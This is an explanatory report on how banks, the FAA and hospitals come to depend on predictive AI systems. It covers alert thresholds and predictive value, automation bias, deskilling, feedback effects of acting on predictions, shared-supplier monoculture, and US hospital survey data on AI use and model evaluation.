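# Dependence on AI in bank fraud detection, air traffic management and hospitals

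## What these systems do and what it means to depend on them

Banks, air traffic authorities and hospitals all have to pick out the cases that need attention from millions of payments, thousands of flights or a few hundred inpatients, often within minutes and sometimes within a fraction of a second. All three now give part of that work to software that turns data into a score or a forecast. Much of this software is called artificial intelligence (AI), some of it loosely. An institution that has used it for years may no longer be able to do the job without it. This dependence matters most when the software is wrong or down, or when staff trust it more than they should.

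### A payment, a flight and a patient

When somebody pays by card, the request travels over a card network to the bank that issued the card. The network operator Visa says its models check each transaction against more than 500 attributes in about a millisecond. They produce a score using up to two years of the account's history, according to a Visa product sheet. The score then goes to the bank, which approves the payment, declines it or flags it for follow-up with the customer.

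Such a fraud system usually combines a model with a set of rules written by people. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on their work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes how a model trained on past transactions first gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, typically the estimated probability of fraud. The rules then use that score, together with facts such as the amount, to accept the payment, decline it or send it to an analyst. One rule might accept every payment that scores below 0.5, and another might hold any payment above a certain sum. If rules conflict, the one with the higher priority applies. In the retail-bank process described in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), the alert goes to the customer, and a fraud specialist takes over if the customer does not reply.

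The aviation case is newer. On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, began limited use of a system for flow management. Flow management means planning routes and departure times so that traffic does not exceed the capacity of airspace and airports. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes software that combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict where flights will conflict. If too many aircraft are due in the same airspace at the same time, SMART can recommend a different route or departure time while the plan can still be changed. FAA staff review the recommendations, and managers at the local facility may accept or ignore them, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Controllers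 still separate aircraft as before.

On a hospital ward the software is usually part of the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software that holds patient data and often supplies the prediction models too. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score based on vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The EHR recalculates it every 15 minutes. When a patient enters the highest-risk category, a message goes automatically to the rapid response team, whose critical care staff assess the patient and decide whether to do anything more. At Duke's hospitals in North Carolina, DIHI, the health system's innovation institute, built a similar tool that updates every 20 minutes and pages staff about patients at risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. After each page it sends no more about that patient for six hours, to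 limit alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after many false ones.

Systems in all three fields follow much the same steps. The software takes in data, computes a score, and raises an alert or acts if the score is above a set value, called the alert threshold. An action follows, and a person may check it at some point. SMART fits this pattern loosely, since it produces forecasts and recommendations rather than a single score to compare with a threshold.

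It matters at what point in the process a person reviews the system's work. At a bank, people mostly see the payments the system has flagged, and a payment with a low score goes through without anyone looking at it. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on card-fraud investigation unrelated to the aviation agency, describes a partial remedy in which analysts also investigate a random sample of transactions to find kinds of fraud that the bank's model misses. Their findings then go back into the system as new rules or training data.

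### Adviser, default, decider

A system can hold one of three roles. It is an adviser when nothing happens until a person acts on its output, as with SMART. It sets a default when its output takes effect unless a person steps in, as when a bank holds a suspicious payment until the customer or a specialist releases it. It is the sole decider when its output takes effect with no person in between. The ECB (2025), the central bank that supervises the euro area's large banks, found both advisers and sole deciders in credit scoring. The models generally support a human decision, but banks sometimes grant small retail loans entirely automatically.

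The same software can have different roles for different actions. A bank's fraud system might automatically accept payments with low fraud scores, send those with middling scores to an analyst, and decline every payment from a blacklisted card. A person then decides only the middle group. A system's formal role can also differ from its role in practice, because a system that is only meant to advise is in effect making the decisions if nobody ever rejects its advice.

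### What an alert is worth

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 800 of the frauds and also flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The 9,990 honest payments it flags are false positives. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 800 out of 10,790, or about 7%. So about 93 in 100 alerts that an analyst opens are for honest payments, even though the system catches 80% of frauds and flags only 1% of honest payments.

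Nothing has gone wrong with the system. Harmless payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, and 1% of a very large number is still a large number. If *p* is the share of true cases, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, then

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If fraud were ten times as common and the software unchanged, the PPV would rise to about 45%. The bank cannot choose the fraud rate *p*, but it can move the threshold for flagging a payment. Suppose that, at the original fraud rate, a higher threshold reduces wrong flags to 0.1% of harmless payments and sensitivity to 60%. The analysts then receive 1,599 alerts, of which 600 are real (38%), and the bank misses 400 frauds instead of 200. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many more missed frauds to accept in exchange for fewer alerts.

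Developers often advertise a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, it gives little information about performance at the threshold in use. The counts in the table are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from about 0.79 to just under 1, depending on how the system ranks payments within the flagged and unflagged groups.

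A model can have a higher AUROC at one hospital than at another but a lower PPV. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a widely used score for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each to catch 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the AUROC was 0.92 and the PPV 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUROC was lower, at 0.85, but the PPV was higher, at 26%, because sepsis was more common there, occurring in 6.4% of the hospital stays analysed against 1.8% at MetroHealth. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied across the four systems, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. Such differences are the reason for external validation, which tests a model on data from a place or time other than those it was built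 on.

### Using a system and depending on it

An institution uses a system when the system takes part in a task, but institutional dependence exists only when the organisation can no longer do the task at the needed volume or quality without that system. One can test for this by removing the system, in thought or in fact, and seeing how much of the task staff can still do and how well. Whatever they do instead is the fallback.

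If the bank in the example lost the model's score and had people review its million payments, the work would take some 16,700 hours at one minute each, or more than 2,000 eight-hour shifts, and customers at the till would not wait. The bank could instead approve every payment, which would let through the 800 frauds that the system would have caught, or decline every payment. It could also use its hand-written rules, or at least those that look only at amounts and places, since rules that need the score would not work. The bank clearly depends on automation, but how much it depends on the learned model varies with the quality of the rules that work without it.

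By contrast, the FAA was using SMART nationwide in late 2026 but did not yet depend on it much. It expanded the tool to all 22 of its en route centres on 10 November. On 1 December its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had kept it separate from the systems that controllers use, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. If SMART had been removed at that point, planners could presumably have gone back to the tools they had used in August. Dependence could grow, because SMART runs within a larger platform that is to replace the FAA's old traffic flow system, and planners will then no longer have the old system to go back to. Two dozen House Democrats had already asked what redundancy exists for an outage of SMART, as CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation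 AI tool* reports.

It is harder to judge how much hospital wards depend on these systems. Nurses take vital signs with or without a score, and staff called rapid response teams before the automatic messages existed. At RWJBarnabas, the teams went into action in 25.3% of high-risk patients' stays before the change and 37.5% after it. The first figure describes hospitals that had not yet built their routines around the alerts, so it may not show what would happen if they lost them now. A hospital that loses the alerts after five years may do worse than it did before it had them, if it has meanwhile dropped other checks or if its staff have suffered deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with a system that does part of the task. Wong and colleagues report that their four health systems were "dependent on these models for clinical care" and so could not test the old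 and new sepsis scores silently side by side. This is testimony rather than a measurement of dependence, because alerts from one version or the other were running throughout.

Dependence in this sense is a property of an organisation. People easily confuse it with over-trust, which is when an individual relies on a system more than its accuracy warrants. A nurse who skips her own assessment because a patient's risk score is low over-trusts the score, even if her ward could stop using it tomorrow without harm. A fraud analyst may doubt every alert he receives, with good reason when only 7% of them are correct, and still work for a bank that has no other way to screen payments. Training might help the nurse, but the bank would still need a second way of working and people who have practised it. Over-trust and dependence can increase each other, and theories differ on how.

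### What goes by the name of AI

A learned model is a system whose scoring rule was fitted to past data rather than written by hand. It can be simple or sophisticated. The Epic Deterioration Index, which its users call AI-enabled, is an ordinal logistic regression, as The Hospitalist notes. It adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a risk, and statisticians used formulas of this kind long before they were sold as AI. It counts as learned because its weights were fitted to data. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has called SMART "dumb AI". Dave Riley, a retired controller, said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that the AI label draws a lot of attention to what he regards as one more tool.

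Bank fraud systems that are called AI often rely heavily on rules written by hand. Aparício and colleagues could switch off about half of the rules in one client's system and about four fifths in another's with no loss of performance. Some rules that had worked well when analysts added them had become less effective as fraudsters changed their methods. If such a system blocks an honest customer, the cause may be the model or a rule that somebody wrote years ago and forgot, and the customer cannot tell which.

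This matters when a failure is used as evidence. The lawmakers' letter about SMART also cited a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours on 13 November, three days after the expansion. A telecommunications fault caused it. The ground stop is evidence of how the FAA copes when its infrastructure fails, but not of whether a learned model plans traffic well. A case involving simple rules or ordinary software cannot show how often a learned model errs, but it can still be relevant to learned models if the failure lay in the surrounding organisation, such as a missing fallback or a reviewer who approved everything.

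### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why an organisation might gradually come to depend on AI, but it cannot show how many have. Surveys count users and safeguards, but only the ones respondents know about and choose to report. Experiments are the best source on automation bias, the measured tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss what the system did not flag, because researchers can supply wrong advice on purpose. However, participants do not face a full shift or real patients. Accuracy checks compare scores with what later happened, without showing whether anyone was better off.

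Outcome studies of hospital alerts for deteriorating patients have difficulty separating the effect of the alerts from that of other changes. Deaths among high-risk patients at RWJBarnabas fell after the alerts were introduced, but much else changed at the same time. The researchers, quoted in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, credit the combination of staff education, greater awareness and the notifications rather than the algorithm. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied four wards that used the same index, and isolated the effect better by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients are nearly alike except that only those above it trigger an alert, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert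 and the response to it. The method is less informative about patients far from the threshold.

Operating records from banks and air traffic authorities cover large-scale, real-world use, but the operator usually decides what to count and publish. Enforcement findings and lawsuits describe single failures in more detail than any other source, but they give no failure rate because investigators go where something has already gone wrong. Outages come closest to the removal test because the system is actually gone. However, most are short, and they tend to take down the records, the messaging and the score together, which makes it hard to tell which loss affected the staff.

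## Theories of how dependence grows

An institution can come to depend on a system without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers have described several ways this can happen. Traffic can outgrow the staff, people can lose their skills or become less attentive, and the system can distort the data used to judge its performance. Institutions that share a supplier can also make the same mistake. Most of this theory comes from studies of factories, cockpits and hiring rather than fraud desks or hospital wards, and some of it predates the machine-learning models now in use.

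### Volume outgrows the staff

If the 1,000,000 payments in the bank example arrive in one day and each of the 10,790 alerts takes five minutes to review, the bank needs about 900 hours of review that day, or 128 people working seven hours each. Spending five minutes on every payment would take about 11,900 people, or 83 hours of work for each fraudulent payment.

If the model fails, the 128 reviewers are as skilled as before and can still examine about 10,750 payments that day, but they no longer know which ones to check. A random selection of that size would include about 11 frauds, whereas the model's alerts included 800.

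A bank can come to depend on a fraud detection model in small steps. The model lets the same staff handle more payments, so the bank takes on more of them or leaves vacancies open. Over time, it bases staffing on the number of alerts rather than the number of payments. If it raises the alert threshold so that alerts fall to 1,599 a day, 19 reviewers are enough, but keeping only 19 cuts its manual review capacity by 85%.

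*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on the long-run effects of AI on society, gives an economic reason for the gap to widen. Human experts need years of training and nobody can copy them, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Speed makes matters worse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that if a computer decides faster than people do and takes more factors into account, they cannot check it in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

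This account would be wrong about a bank whose traffic had grown several times over if its hand-written rules still stopped nearly as much fraud after it lost the model. Aparício and colleagues could switch off many of their clients' rules without loss, but the rest of the system was still running, so their result does not show how well rules would work alone. Hospital wards are less exposed to this mechanism because the number of beds limits the number of patients, and nurses see every patient anyway.

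### Practice disappears with the routine work

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about conventional automatic control rather than learned models, mainly in process industries, with some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator mostly watches, and takes over when something goes wrong.

Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a once-experienced operator who has to take over from an automated system may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of the process also suffers, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process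 was doing. Someone who has to step in during an emergency has no such time, and emergencies call for more skill than usual.

The loss of manual skills can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

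Bainbridge's reasoning fits some jobs better than others. A fraud analyst who opens 84 alerts in a seven-hour day, about six of them real frauds, gets plenty of practice at judging doubtful payments. Bainbridge made an exception for plants with frequent alarms, because their operators keep thinking about the process and controlling it. But the analyst does not practise finding fraud that the model has not flagged. Her reasoning would fit air traffic planners better if software gave them a good plan on most days and they had to make their own only when the software failed.

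If Bainbridge is right about a task, people who have used a reliable system for years will do it worse unaided than colleagues who never had one. An early result from colonoscopy supports her view. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when endoscopists who routinely used AI lost access to it.

### Attention goes elsewhere

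Staff who keep their skills may still stop monitoring automated systems. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. People commonly neglect automation because it has raised too many false alarms.

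According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about monitoring automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A nurse with six patients and a warning system that is nearly always right will attend to whatever is visibly going wrong. This is usually sensible, but the nurse may overlook a case that the system misses.

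Checking a good system also brings little reward. The bank's 989,210 unflagged payments include 200 frauds, or one in about 4,950. An auditor who sampled them at random, spending five minutes on each, would find one fraud roughly every 59 working days, even if she recognised every fraud she saw. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source where little happens. She added that requiring them to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

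In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits. Both errors can occur at the same bank. Analysts who see mostly false alerts may start to dismiss them, while nobody questions the payments that the model has let through. Parasuraman and Riley attribute the false alarms to designers who set the alert threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

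A theory that allows for both too much and too little reliance is hard to refute unless it specifies in advance which to expect. Parasuraman and Riley conceded that reliance is hard to predict because the factors behind it interact and individuals differ widely. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a condition that is easier to test. They would be wrong if busy people caught planted errors as often in a system that is nearly always right as in one that often fails.

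This kind of inattention is over-trust, and it leads to dependence only after a further step. Errors that nobody notices go unreported, so managers see few recorded faults and may cut the remaining checks. The institution then has no other way to catch what the system misses.

### Acting on a prediction changes the data

Even an attentive institution may struggle to tell how good its model is. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients with a certain warning sign would deteriorate without treatment. A model flags all 1,000, staff treat them, and only 100 deteriorate. The hospital's records now show a risk of 10% for patients with the sign, instead of 30%, so the model appears to have overestimated the danger threefold, even though its alerts helped prevent the harm. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and alerts staff only to risks above 20%, the next 1,000 such patients will trigger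 no alert, and 300 will deteriorate unless staff treat them for some other reason.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated how acting on models' predictions affects their later accuracy, using 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The simulations varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, the specificity of a model that predicted death (the share of harmless cases it correctly left unflagged) fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. It fell by 8% to 15% if the model was built after the hospital had started using another for acute kidney injury. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

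The result with the earlier kidney model is the most directly relevant to dependence, because a hospital that wants to replace its model may have to build the new one from data that the old one has influenced.

The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Vaid and colleagues simulated only models that sort intensive care patients into two classes, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model's advice or how much following it will help. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, their co-author Girish Nadkarni warned against viewing predictive models as unreliable but said they need regular maintenance. Vaid recommended that health systems track the patients affected by predictions.

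Later work also treats this as a problem of evaluation. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* uses the term "early warning paradox" for the bias that interventions introduce, and cautions that observational studies cannot fully attribute a change in outcomes to the model. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months with their models and thresholds unchanged, and attributes the changes in the systems' behaviour to the conditions of use. Those conditions could include new kinds of patients and new working habits as well as the effects of the alerts, so the study is weaker evidence for this mechanism than the simulation is.

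At a bank, a wrong alert can look correct, whereas a hospital patient who recovers after treatment makes a correct alert look wrong. No cardholder later disputes a blocked payment, so the bank may never learn whether it was fraud. If the bank counts every blocked payment as fraud, the model appears to have been right each time. If it leaves blocked payments out of the training data, the next model has no examples of the payments that the last one scored as most suspicious. The bank learns some of the answers from customers who confirm or deny a payment, and it could learn more by letting a small random share of flagged payments through. Letting through 1% of the alerts in the example would mean 108 payments a day, about eight of them fraudulent.

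If successive versions of a model stayed accurate even though nobody had recorded which people the earlier versions affected, that would be evidence against this mechanism. This is most likely to happen where staff ignore the alerts or the treatment has little effect, and a hospital in that position has little reason to run the model.

### Shared suppliers make errors coincide

Institutions that buy the same model share its mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even under normal conditions, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is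 still available.

Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. Let that factor be 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The human evaluators then put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. On average, a firm's hire is worth:

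| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both use it, each gets 1.236 instead of the 1.241 it would get if they used separate evaluators. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates afresh.

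The loss in this case is only about 0.5%. If the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, the loss disappears and the firms do better by sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%, and describe a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

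This result does not apply directly to hospitals or fraud desks, because two hospitals do not compete for the same deteriorating patient. The older worry about monoculture, that everyone fails at once, is more relevant to them. Suppose ten banks each have a model with a 20% chance of missing a new type of fraud. If the models err independently, the fraud works at two banks on average, and the chance that it works at all ten is about one in ten million. If the banks share one model, the average is still two, but there is a 20% chance that the fraud works at all ten. A shared model can also cause every bank to refuse the same honest customer.

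Still, customers of the same supplier may not miss the same cases. The sepsis score that Wong and colleagues tested, for example, needed very different thresholds at different health systems. This mechanism would matter little if customers who share a supplier missed the same kinds of cases no more often than customers of different suppliers.

### From organisations to society

Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed as workers and taxpayers. If institutions such as banks come to depend on AI instead of people to do the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

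Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition increases dependence on AI, because firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not. Taxes and regulation also burden human labour far more than AI systems. The pressure that affects banks and hospitals most directly is "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect a machine to take over a task, employers have less reason to train staff for it and individuals have less reason to learn it. Skilled staff can therefore become scarce before the machine is ready, which increases the need for it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such changes could reinforce each other until people permanently lose influence over what happens to them, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

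This argument about incentives assumes much more than the bank example does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A bank can lose its reviewing capacity to a model no better than today's, but people in general lose their economic leverage only if AI can replace most kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through a great deal of automation. If it stayed there while AI took over a large part of office work, that would be evidence against their argument.

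### The case that dependence is harmless

People have always come to depend on better methods. Communications of the ACM notes that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to copyists, but that each advance also brought progress. Publishers do not keep copyists as a backup for their presses. By the same reasoning, a bank that cannot go back to checking payments by hand is no worse off than one that cannot go back to paper ledgers. The new method should be judged on whether it does the job better, counting its failures.

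Manual work fails too. Without a score to guide them, the bank's 128 reviewers would find about 11 of the day's 1,000 frauds, even if they recognised every one they saw. A person watching a ward monitor has the same trouble staying alert as a person watching software. Bainbridge accepted that engineers install automatic control because it can do the job better than the operator. She cited a study in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. Comparing a real system with an expert who is always attentive and well practised is therefore misleading.

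Institutions can also pay for a fallback. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice instead. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. If each of the bank's reviewers spent half an hour a day looking for fraud without the score, the bank would need about 138 reviewers instead of 128. This practice would preserve their skill, but they could still check only about 1% of payments. To check the rest, the bank would need a second automated method, such as rules that work without the score or a model from another supplier.

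These are good reasons not to treat dependence as harmful in itself. But the comparison with printing is less reassuring about undetected errors. A stopped press is easy to notice, but a fraud model can go on producing plausible scores after fraudsters have changed their methods. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and warned that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until the fault is out of control. She also thought that training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses, because no simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

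A fallback costs money every year and brings no visible return until the main system fails. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, a bank that pays for ten extra reviewers and a second model is at a disadvantage against one that does not, at least until both lose their main system.

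## Surveys of who uses these systems, who supplies them and who checks them

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, runs a yearly survey of US hospitals that covers their use of AI, its suppliers and the checks on it. The latest questionnaire (2026) defines AI broadly, including machine learning and generative AI (software that produces text or images), but also "non-machine learning predictive models" such as APACHE IV, a score for how ill intensive care patients are. Like the Epic Deterioration Index, APACHE is a regression fitted to past patients' records, so a hospital can report using AI even if it uses only a formula that its doctors would call statistics.

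### How many hospitals use predictive models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Chang and colleagues define predictive AI as models that classify people or give them a risk score. They work for the federal office that funds the survey behind these figures.

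Hospitals varied widely in their use of predictive AI in 2024. Among those in multi-hospital systems, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 96% among the largest hospitals and 59% among those with fewer than 100 beds. It was 90% among customers of the leading electronic health record (EHR) vendor and 50% among other hospitals.

These groups overlap because large hospitals often belong to systems. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) tried to separate them using the 2025 survey in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Among hospitals alike in size, ownership, location and finances, those in a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI. Those with an EHR from Epic, the market leader, were 21 points more likely to use it.

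The 2025 survey also found lower use, with 57% of hospitals having predictive AI integrated with their EHR, down from 71% the year before. Richwine and colleagues do not discuss why. Part of the gap comes from how the analyses treated respondents who did not know. Chang and colleagues left them out of the calculation, while the 2025 analysis counted them as non-users. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) kept more of the uncertain respondents when they analysed the 2024 answers in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, and their figures add up to 68.5% instead of 71%.

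The wording of the questions probably explains more. The 2024 survey covered models whose output appeared in the EHR or in an app launched from it. The 2025 survey covered models integrated into the EHR and, separately, models that were not. A hospital whose staff open a separate app from the EHR could have answered yes in 2024 and chosen "not integrated" in 2025. Hospitals did not abandon these models in large numbers, since 1,752 of 2,174 respondents (81%) in 2024 and 1,712 of 2,203 (78%) in 2025 reported a predictive model or a predictive use in some form, before weighting.

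The rise from 66% to 71% also needs some caution because the question format changed. In 2023 respondents picked the types of model they used from a list, and in 2024 they answered yes or no for each type, which may have led more of them to say yes. Answers are also sometimes inconsistent within a year. In 2025, 1,605 hospitals said they used predictive AI, but 1,622 said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks.

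Predicting those risks was the most common use in both 2023 and 2024, at about 92% of hospitals with predictive AI. Use grew fastest in office work, with the share of these hospitals using predictive AI for billing rising from 36% to 61% over the same year, and for scheduling from 51% to 67%. The 2025 figure for each is 53% of all hospitals, rather than of those with predictive AI. As shares of all hospitals, the 2024 figures would be about 43% and 48%, so use probably kept growing, although the 2025 count also includes tools outside the EHR.

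In a billing office, as at a bank's fraud desk, the volume of work can outgrow the staff once software handles the routine cases.

Some of the growth comes from a small number of purchasing decisions. Among hospitals that had predictive AI but got none of it from their EHR vendor, the share using it for billing rose from 13% to 73% in one year. Chang and colleagues attribute such large changes partly to adoption by whole hospital systems. A system that buys one product for 40 hospitals appears in the survey as up to 40 adoptions, and all 40 hospitals could lose the product on the same day.

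Generative AI has spread faster. The share of hospitals using generative AI tools integrated with the EHR nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, which is not far above the 56% expected from hospitals' own plans in 2024. Richwine and colleagues put use in 2025 at 77%, more than double the 2024 rate, but their figure includes tools that are not integrated with the EHR. The main use is drafting clinical notes from recordings of appointments, which 73% of hospitals reported.

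### Who supplies the models

Of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 80% used models from their EHR vendor, 52% used models from another company and 50% used models they had developed themselves. In 2025 these shares were 74%, 68% and 55%. In the 2023 survey, 26% of hospitals with predictive models used all three sources and 24% used only their EHR vendor's models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which covers a Health Affairs study of the survey.

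The last of these figures may overstate how much hospitals can do alone. Richwine and colleagues suspect that hospitals made most of the AI they call self-developed by modifying commercial models. If a supplier withdrew the original model, the hospital might lose its version too.

Researchers using the same survey disagree on how much power electronic health record (EHR) vendors have. Chang and colleagues see signs of an active and competitive market in which hospitals are not tied to their EHR vendor for office tasks. Everson and colleagues think a handful of EHR vendors may be able to shape competition among AI companies.

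Who supplies a hospital's AI seems to depend on the task. In 2025, 77% of hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients got it only from their electronic health record (EHR) vendor, whereas 73% of those that used AI to help read medical images got it only from other sources. Software that drafts messages inside the EHR has to be closely integrated with it, while image software can do more on its own.

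A hospital that buys AI from several suppliers does not necessarily have a backup for any one tool. It may buy its sepsis score from one company and its scheduling software from another, and neither can replace the other. Among hospitals using AI for clinical decision support, 41% had tools both from their EHR vendor and from elsewhere, but those tools could be for quite different decisions. The survey also does not show how many hospitals share a particular model. Epic supplies the EHR to 53% of hospitals, which makes the shared errors that worry critics of monoculture possible, but customers choose which of its models to switch on.

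### Who checks the models

In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated it for accuracy on their own data, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after deployment. The figures in the Health Affairs study of the 2023 survey were much lower, at 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to MedTech Dive.

Hospitals did not become that much more careful in a year. The survey asks what share of a hospital's models it has evaluated, with answers from "all" through "most", "some" and "few" to "none". The figure of 82% includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Chang and colleagues also give the stricter count:

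| Check | At least a few models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| After deployment | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

The Health Affairs figures are close to the 2023 share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models, so they almost certainly use that stricter count. By that count, the share of hospitals checking for accuracy rose by 8 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, and the share checking for bias rose by 13. The share that checked at least a few models barely changed, so most of the improvement came from hospitals that already checked some models and began checking more.

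Everson and colleagues apply the stricter count to the 2024 answers and again get lower figures: 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% for monitoring after deployment. Their analysis covers 1,752 hospitals, compared with 1,587 in the other, because it also includes hospitals whose models were not integrated with the EHR. These extra hospitals seem to have done little checking. About 47% of the 1,752 hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% did none of them to that extent.

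The stricter count is the better guide to whether a hospital can rely on its models, because a hospital that has tested only two of its ten models does not know whether the other eight work on its patients.

Hospitals with fewer resources check their models less. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in systems had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals, down slightly from 44%. Paige Nong, who led the Health Affairs study, said in a press release quoted by Fierce Healthcare that hospitals with fewer resources are buying models "off the shelf", which can mean the models were designed for quite different patients. The study found more local checking at hospitals that built their own models, since building and checking models require similar expertise.

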